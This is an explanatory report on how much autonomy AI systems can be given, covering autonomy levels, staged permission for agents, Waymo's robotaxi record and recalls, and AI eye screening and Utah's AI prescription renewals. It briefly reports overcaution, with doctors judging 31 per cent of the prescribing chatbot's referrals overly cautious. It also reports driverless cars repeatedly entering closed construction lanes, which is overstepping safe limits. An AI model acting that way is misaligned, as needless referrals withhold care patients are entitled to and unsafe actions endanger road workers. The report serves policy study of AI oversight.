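# Whether AI systems can be given more autonomy to society's benefit without instability or ethical compromise

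## What AI autonomy is and what is at stake when it grows

The autonomy of an AI system is how far it may act without a person directing or approving what it does. A spam filter that deletes messages on its own has some autonomy, while a program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to read, correct and send has almost none, even though drafting a contract is much harder. Most software returns an answer and leaves a person to act on it. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things.

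Researchers and companies do not agree on a stricter definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The paper also cites a study in which users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

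Delegation means giving an AI system a decision or task, along with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this from splitting a job into parts. Delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. How well anyone can answer for it depends on human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand, correct, stop or overrule the system in time to affect the outcome.

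### Autonomy and capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something developers choose. A weak agent that runs simple calculations in the background unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask its user before every action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools can expand or limit that capacity.

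Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, makes a similar distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework separates an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to reach a goal. The possible harm depends on both. For example, an agent without access to a payment card cannot overspend, however long it runs without supervision.

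### Five levels and one trip

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their own example is a research request, but booking a trip shows the differences more clearly because it ends in a payment. Suppose a user wants four days in Lisbon for under €900, and the agent has the same model, browser and saved payment card at every level.

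When the user is the operator, she does the planning. She decides to look at flights before hotels, opens the airline sites and makes the payment herself. The agent sorts fares or summarises reviews when she asks, and it may suggest a cheaper airport, but it doesn't act until she agrees.

A user who acts as a collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a travel plan and the user edits it directly. She chooses the neighbourhood herself and leaves the agent to watch fares, and both can work at once. If the agent starts filling in a booking form with the wrong dates, she can take over and finish it.

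When the user acts as a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the search, and asks her for what only she knows, such as whether a six o'clock departure is worth saving €60. She no longer controls the agent directly, and can pause it or ask for changes only by sending it messages. The agent needs to ask its questions early enough, since a question about dates is of little use once it has paid for a hotel.

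The approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. The agent picks the flight and the hotel, then asks her to confirm the finished itinerary. Feng and colleagues warn that users at this level may approve without looking, and that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential. If the user has asked to approve payments above €200, the agent can buy a non-refundable €150 ticket without asking her.

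At the highest level of autonomy, the user is an observer. The agent books and pays for a flight, and if that flight sells out, the agent changes the dates and continues. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, which prevents further purchases but does not refund earlier ones. Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see a possible use in closed test environments or for material so complex that a user's intervention would add errors.

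These levels describe how a system is designed to be used, but actual use can drift from the design. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes credit-scoring tools that lenders introduced as decision support. Reviewers increasingly deferred to the scores, until the tools were in effect making the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, explains much of this shift. A traveller who clicks "approve" at every prompt is likewise close to being an observer, even though the design makes them an approver.

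Engin and Hand would therefore track separately who decides, how independently the system runs, and who answers for the result. They would also watch for turning points, such as when people can no longer check every output and start checking only a sample. They concede that if the categories shifted too often, everyone would be unsure of the rules. The five levels are still usable despite their objection, provided someone measures the level of autonomy in use as well as the level in the design.

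### Capability, permission and staged permission

Several proposals from 2026 turn the distinction between capability and autonomy into a rule for organisations. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe the one they developed at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do on a scale from C1 to C5. That rating limits what the company may allow it to do, on a matching scale from A1 to A5. Reviewers then weigh the possible damage, whether people could undo it and who would be accountable, and choose a level at or below that limit. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the system needs a redesign.

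Two of the company's deployed systems operate one level below the highest level of autonomy they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole repair unsupervised, but a person approves consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment can't be corrected once it is down the well. The company can raise or lower either system's permission without reassessing what the system is capable of.

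Permission also depends on the setting and the task. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine that is fit to work alone in a warehouse but is not therefore entitled to work alone in a care home. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the same reasoning to online accounts, where permission to compare product listings should not include permission to pay. For the Lisbon trip, a user could let the agent search freely without giving it her payment card.

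Once permission is separate from capability, the two can grow at different rates. Gradual delegation means handing over authority in steps, each conditional on evidence from the last. Staged permission is a formal rule for doing this, which specifies the evidence required to grant the next step and the failures that lead to its withdrawal.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give such a rule in full. Their agent holds a separate tier for each skill, from observing, through drafting in isolation and drafting for approval, to acting alone under monitoring. The main measure is the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. Promotion requires all of the following:

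- ρ is lower than it was three batches earlier;
- ρ is at or below a fixed limit;
- enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, where a validated one exists;
- a person has recorded an explicit authorisation.

Suppose travellers corrected 6 of an agent's 50 bookings three batches ago and 1 of 50 in the latest batch. The rate has fallen from 12 per cent to 2 per cent, so with a limit of 4 per cent the agent meets the first two conditions, but it still cannot promote itself. Demotion is automatic when ρ passes a second threshold, or when requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet every condition again and a person must authorise it again.

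Read literally, the rule never lets an agent advance if it has needed no corrections from the start, because a rate of zero cannot fall. A more serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja raise themselves, is that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking. Singapore's digital ministry links over-trust to a record of past reliability in its notice of the country's framework (MDDI, 2026, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). A good record at one stage can therefore weaken the checking that is supposed to justify moving to the next. Weber and Taneja recommend testing reviewers with planted checks.

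Other proposals add detail to the scheme. *Soei* (2026) defines levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, and lists the records required for each. An agent can lose its level if its results worsen after a model upgrade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that evidence of good analysis does not count as evidence that an agent can safely execute decisions alone. It also allows demotion to be faster than promotion, with cooling-off periods to prevent agents from moving rapidly back and forth between levels.

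The evidence that staged permission works for AI agents is thin. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one AI model grading another's answers. It tested whether the system could detect and repair a drop in quality, but did not test the promotion rule.

### Autonomy certificates

In these schemes, the organisation that wants to use an agent usually also judges it. Feng and colleagues propose an outside check called an autonomy certificate, a digital document that records the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools and models in a given environment. A government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests before deciding.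 A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

To find an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest running it on a set of tasks without a user, then gradually adding user involvement until it reaches a required score. But the test doesn't show whether an agent failed without a user because its designers made it stop for approval or because the task was beyond it. Only a designed stop can be relied on when a stronger model takes over the work.

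Certification of agents exists, but for qualities other than their level of autonomy. BSI, the British standards body, audits organisations under the AIUC-1 scheme, which covers privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks. Outside testing of any sort is still uncommon. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) cites an index of 30 deployed agents, 23 of which had no third-party testing.

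### Benefit, instability and ethical compromise

A benefit here means a gain, over whatever the system replaced, to the people it serves or affects, such as lives saved, hours freed or a service that reaches more people. If teams don't set a target in advance, they can call almost any result a success. Arora and colleagues ask teams to define the comparison before they build anything. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, their example is cutting delays by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes.

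Instability covers failures that spread or that people cannot undo. In a correlated failure, many copies of a system fail at once, even without interacting, because they share the same flaw or dependency. For example, a thousand AI travel agents built on one model might all misread the same fare rule on the same morning. In a cascade, a failure spreads because automated systems react to one another faster than people can step in, even if the systems share no flaw. Booking agents might, for instance, cancel and rebook in response to price swings that other agents' bookings caused. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models could produce both kinds of failure together.

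An action, or a grant of authority, is reversible if it can be undone without too much harm or expense. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and would require stricter controls for sending. The reversibility of a grant of authority is harder to judge. A firm can switch off its booking agent immediately, but if it has let its travel staff go, it has no travel staff to take over the bookings.

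Two of the four forms of ethical compromise considered in this report are unfair treatment and loss of recourse. Unfair treatment includes an uneven spread of risk. Tomašev and colleagues fear that careful verification could become a luxury, leaving poorer users with less reliable agents. Recourse is an affected person's practical ability to have a decision explained, contested and corrected. A system can remove it by making decisions faster than anyone answers complaints.

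A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. Long chains of agents delegating to other agents make such gaps more likely, since the person who assigned the task cannot audit agents several steps down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at set points in the chain an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask that person for new authority. Because software owns nothing, whoever runs the agent would have to bear that liability. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against the opposite injustice, the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation keeps a person in the process to take the blame for outcomes that person could not control.

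The remaining form is the erosion of human judgement. When agents take over routine work, people handle only the hard cases, without the practice that routine work gave them. Tomašev and colleagues propose returning some tasks to people to maintain their skills, although this reduces efficiency.

### How fast to hand over authority

Supporters of gradual delegation hold that AI systems should gain authority only as evidence justifies it. They argue that small steps keep mistakes small and leave time to withdraw authority. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages from assistance to governed autonomy, in which each advance depends on demonstrated reliability.

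Rapid delegation means giving AI systems authority as soon as they seem able to use it, and correcting faults afterwards. Its supporters regard the benefits lost by waiting as a harm, and expect real use to expose faults that trials miss. They can also argue that human approval is often a bottleneck, and IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

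Machines already hold authority of this sort in fields as different as taxi driving and welfare administration. Five questions allow a comparison between them:

1. What did people hand over, and in what steps?
2. What did society gain?
3. What failed, and how far did the failure spread?
4. Who bore the harm, and could they contest it?
5. Could people take the authority back?

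## Driverless taxis in California

A driverless taxi does all of a driver's job. The passenger picks a destination and can call for help but cannot take the wheel, which makes the passenger an observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme. California has allowed driverless cars on public roads since 2018, under permits that companies earn in stages. By June 2026, only Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, held a permit to run a driverless service there beyond testing.

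### Four permissions from two agencies

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers to ride in it.

| Permission | Agency | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Trained test drivers with good driving records |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, a link to remote staff, a plan for dealing with police |
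| Driverless deployment | DMV | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, a year of reports on crashes, hard braking and stalled cars |
| Paid driverless rides | Commission | The DMV's deployment permit, insurance, a passenger safety plan |

The DMV adopted the mileage minimums in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the 2018 rules required no minimum mileage to move from one permit to the next. Waymo earned its permits under the 2018 rules.

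A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.8* requires it to cover cybersecurity and the safety of the AI itself, among other things, and the department may ask outside experts to review it. Each permit applies only within an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types and weather in which the car is supposed to drive. To extend that domain, a company must normally test for another 25,000 miles and update its safety case.

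The final decision still depends on judgement. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", and Inside Global Tech, a legal analysis site, points out that the regulations never define the phrase.

The commission leaves driving safety to the DMV and looks at the passenger's experience. A company has to explain how it would respond to a hostile person outside the car, help a blind passenger find the right vehicle and answer complaints. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a decision by the commission's staff, describes how Waymo's authority grew. The commission approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County in August 2023. Approvals followed for parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and for San José in 2025. In November 2025 the DMV approved further parts of northern and southern California and a new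 vehicle, the Ojai. The commission's staff approved both in August 2026.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, once ran a rival service. In August 2023, days after the commission let it expand to round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Instead of doing either, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

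On 2 October 2023 a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human operator, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

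The car's behaviour and doubts about the company's account of it each gave the regulator a reason to act. The doubts matter for any system that grants permission in stages and relies on the company for most of the evidence. A regulator can restrict a car that handles one situation badly, but setting a safe limit is harder when the regulator cannot trust the company's reports.

### Waymo's safety record

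Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 150 million of those miles were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Over the whole distance, its cars had 0.01 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas.

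At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 57 such crashes. Waymo puts the difference between expected and actual crashes at 55. Its published rates are rounded, but its more exact figure of a 94.82 per cent reduction implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

A count of three is small enough that chance could have affected it. The statistical method Waymo uses gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is about 85 per cent below the expected 58. Less serious outcomes, which are more common, were also below the benchmark. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent below it, a difference of 841 crashes, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent below it.

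The gain is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, a common type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 88 such collisions with injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected. At intersections, they were in 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than expected.

Given these figures, a 50,000-mile test can prove little about serious crashes. A typical human driver would have, on average, about 0.01 of them over that distance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below the human benchmark, a company would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. A first permit therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case, which the crash record can confirm only after the cars are in wide use.

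### How the human benchmark works

Waymo calculates the benchmark by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes, taken from state records, by estimates of the miles people drove. It includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. Because it counts vehicles instead of crashes, a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. If Waymo counted crashes for human drivers but vehicles for itself, its fleet would look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

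Some streets are more dangerous than others, so the researchers adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 0.4 serious crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and drive equally in both. Their average is 0.25. If a robotaxi company does 80 per cent of its driving downtown, a fair benchmark is 0.34, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this calculation over many small areas.

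The other main adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury accordingly. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so the 0.21 figure does not depend on it.

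The company carries out this analysis of its own product. That is a reason for caution, although outsiders can check much of the work. Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data behind its results. Its researchers have also described the method in peer-reviewed journals. Some choices still favour the company or leave gaps:

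- A crash counts only if something touched the Waymo, so a car that made two others collide would not appear.
- If Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it lists the crash's status as "unknown" in the serious-injury category.
- The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites found a similar advantage over newer cars, with 90 per cent fewer injury claims.
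- Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison, even after 271.3 million miles.

Some Waymo miles may not replace human ones, because the cars sometimes drive empty. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, with passengers on board for 32.3 million of them. If all the empty driving were extra traffic, and the same share held across all five areas, Waymo's rate per mile of passenger travel would be about 0.02, which is double the published rate but still a tenth of the benchmark. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

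More importantly, the crash data omit harm without a collision. They include a crash in which another driver hits a stalled Waymo, but not the delay when a stalled Waymo blocks an ambulance or a tram full of passengers. As early as January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority complained to the commission about driverless cars that blocked traffic for minutes to hours, often at junctions and on bus routes. For a long time, the DMV had no systematic record of such stops and learned of them from social media and news reports.

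### Failures across the fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that staff could not answer them quickly, and cars stalled in the road.

Having driverless cars send requests to remote workers is a sensible precaution, but it can leave cars waiting when too many need human oversight at once. Suppose ten workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If 800 cars each send one request every two hours, the workers receive 400 an hour and can easily keep up. If a power cut makes every car send two an hour, the total rises to 1,600, and the queue grows by 1,000 an hour.

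This was a correlated failure, because the cars depended on the same remote staff, rather than a cascade of the kind seen in financial markets. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, and the company updated its software for blackouts. The state's new 2026 rules require companies to report, for each stalled car, how long it stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stalled at the same time.

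Other faults came from the software the cars share. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could stop for a school bus and then drive on too early. The NHTSA filing covers software releases from 20 August 2025 until a new version on 5 November. A recall of this kind is mostly an update that the company sends to its own cars. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal agencies are separately investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

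In April 2026, an empty Waymo encountered a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. The incident revealed a fault in Waymo's cars, and the recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*).

The freeway failures are the best documented, because the same kind of error recurred after each attempted fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two rounds. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

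One passenger told a television station that the car sped up to about 70 miles per hour in the closed lane and that nobody answered his calls. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he felt "completely helpless". Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June, and the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Even with the new software, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, when cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident that week, a Waymo appeared to try to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* called the driverless freeway service an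 "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting fix for this problem, so it kept its cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars followed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The company had already finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

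### What a good average says about rare failures

These failures do not cancel the safety record. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoided about one serious crash for every 5 million miles driven, over a total of 271.3 million miles. If a fault across the fleet had caused ten more serious crashes in one night, the total would have been 13 instead of 3, still 78 per cent below the human benchmark. On this measure, only a very large shared failure would make the cars worse than human drivers.

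Waymo's average crash rate doesn't show how likely a failure that affects many cars at once is. The confidence interval for that rate assumes that crashes happen independently, as they mostly do among human drivers. But thousands of cars running the same software might all misread the same arrangement of cones for the same reason, which thousands of human drivers would not do. For a citywide emergency, the useful sample size is the number of emergencies the fleet has been through, which is tiny compared with the number of miles it has driven. Another 100 million ordinary miles could reveal almost nothing about how the fleet would behave after an earthquake.

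The average also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. This is reasonable for measuring the overall benefit, but the pooled record gives only limited reassurance to a regulator deciding whether to trust a new update. The crash rate also leaves out the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, even though each put a car where road workers might have been standing.

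Because its driverless cars share software, Waymo could update all of them between 16 and 29 June, whereas no authority could retrain thousands of human drivers in two weeks. This helps only if the update works, and within months there was reason to doubt that for both school buses and construction zones.

Supporters of faster expansion have a serious argument. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If the human benchmark is even roughly right, every month of delay on city streets leads to injuries that could have been avoided. The argument is weaker for freeways, where Waymo has published no comparable benchmark. It also relies on crash rates, which leave out blocked roads and are a poor measure of the risk that many cars will fail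 together on a rare night. It makes sense to judge the two kinds of risk separately, using the crash record to decide whether the service is worth having, and tests of blackouts, road closures and overloaded remote staff to decide how many cars may depend on the same systems.

### Who bears the risk

Waymo's cars benefit many people who never chose to ride in them, including pedestrians and cyclists, whom they injure less often than human drivers do. Groups for blind people were among the 29 organisations and individuals that supported the company's latest expansion in California. Part of the risk from the cars' remaining faults falls on people who had no choice, such as road workers and children leaving school buses.

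Waymo is clearly the one that must answer for a crash, because it owns the cars, files the recalls and has to show that it can pay damages. This makes a responsibility gap less likely than with a chain of separate agents. But people have less recourse for harm short of a crash. San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion, citing the San Francisco blackout as evidence that stalled cars could block its buses and trams. It also wanted local governments to have a say. Huneycutt ruled that these were not valid grounds for a protest, since the DMV handles road safety and the commission had already settled local control. The commission's staff did ask Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions, and approved the expansion after Waymo answered.

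Police officers can now issue a notice against a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, although the company itself passes the notice to the DMV. Emergency officials can now also order cars out of an area, and the company must relay the order to its fleet within two minutes.

### Withdrawing one permission

In 2023 the DMV had to choose between a voluntary agreement with Cruise and stopping its service. The rules of April 2026 let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, or require a test driver in the car. The DMV used this power narrowly in the freeway ban, which took effect two days after the Burlingame incidents. The ban removed the permission that the evidence concerned and left the city service running. People lost a convenience, but the permission was easy to withdraw because other drivers and taxis were still available.

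In that respect staged permission worked as intended. It resembles Weber and Taneja's skill-by-skill rule for AI agents, but California's version has no numerical trigger. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones 13 times in April and May, and the company twice restricted freeway driving and then resumed it. Eleven more incidents followed before the DMV imposed its ban. The DMV withdrew permission quickly in November, but freeway driving had resumed too early in June.

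Another argument is that the ban was too narrow. Closed lanes, an officer's hand signals and a school bus's stop sign all require a car to obey a temporary instruction that overrides the usual rules of the road. If the cars' failures in these situations have a common cause, removing them from freeways leaves part of the problem on city streets. But a wider ban would have given up real safety gains for little benefit if the causes are separate. The public recall documents describe the faults one at a time and do not show whether they share a cause.

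The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. A software update and a few weeks without errors would be weak evidence, because the November recall lists no incidents for three months after the June update, and then the errors returned. The DMV could instead allow freeway driving again with a test driver on board, send the cars past many different road closures, and decide in advance how many errors would keep the ban in place.

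## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

California's regulator must judge how much error-free driving would justify reopening the freeways. Medical regulators face a similar problem when an AI system makes a decision that would normally need a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease, after a clinical trial had measured its accuracy. In 2026 Utah instead waived part of its law so that a company's AI could start renewing prescriptions, and the state is collecting most of the evidence as patients use the service.

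### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It affects about a third of people with diabetes and can blind them, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Medical societies recommend a yearly eye exam, but many patients never see a specialist. An AI system, first sold as IDx-DR and now as LumineticsCore, lets ordinary clinics do the exam. A trained operator photographs the patient's eyes, and the software immediately decides whether the patient needs a specialist. No specialist has to interpret the image, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

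The trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues' *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used wider photographs and detailed retinal scans. The software had to detect retinopathy that was more than mild, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye.

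The system correctly identified 87.2 per cent of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and 90.7 per cent of those who did not (its specificity), against targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

In the trial, 23.8 per cent of patients had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients with usable images, the software would refer 208 of the 238 who had the disease and miss the other 30. It would also refer 71 patients without the disease. About three-quarters of the patients it referred would have the disease, as would about 4 per cent of those it cleared.

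Later trials tested the system's effects in practice. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an AI exam at their clinic or to the usual advice to visit an eye doctor. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that everyone in the AI group completed the exam. Under usual care, 22 per cent did, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. Most of the difference probably comes from sparing patients a second appointment, which is possible because the AI exam takes only ten minutes and needs no specialist.

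An exam helps only if patients with bad results get treatment. A trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, followed 275 patients who needed a referral. Only 51.5 per cent of those who got the AI's result immediately went to the follow-up appointment, though that was higher than the 39.6 per cent among those who waited for a human grader.

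The software also saves specialists' time. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports a trial that randomly assigned 105 clinic days to use the AI or not. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on AI days and 1.14 on the others, a gain of 40 per cent.

The maker, Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study, funded by the company, of a version with a cheaper handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients. Accuracy is harder to establish in everyday use than in a trial, because nobody rereads the image after the software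 clears a patient. A missed case comes to light only at a later exam.

### Why eye screening was easier to delegate

The software is limited to one question about one disease. It cannot start a treatment, and a specialist can correct a mistaken referral if the patient keeps the appointment. If the software misses the disease, the next yearly exam may detect it, but some patients will lose sight before then or not come back.

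The software's answers can also be checked. A reading centre can give an independent answer for every patient. Nearly a quarter of the participants had the disease, so a trial of 900 people could measure how often the software missed it.

Digital Diagnostics also accepts liability for the system by contract, in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement gives the company a financial reason to keep the software accurate, and it spares family doctors from answering for retinal readings they are not trained to check. A patient would still have to discover the missed diagnosis and prove that it caused harm.

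### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The chatbot looks for a more recent prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. A renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the chatbot is not allowed to change the drug or the dose.

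The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to a year. The state's licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice, or to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. All other state and federal law still applies, and injured patients keep their right to sue. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

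The list of about 190 eligible drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
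2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

This is staged permission, but the agreement sets no pass mark for anything the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The state can therefore decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic, so the company could comply fully and still miss serious cases.

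### Results of the first phase

About three months after the January launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at worst a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

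Figures for the first five months came out in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overly cautious.

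Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two approved in 97 per cent of cases. This figure favours the AI because the second doctor saw only the disputed renewals, and so could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase.

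### The physicians' objections

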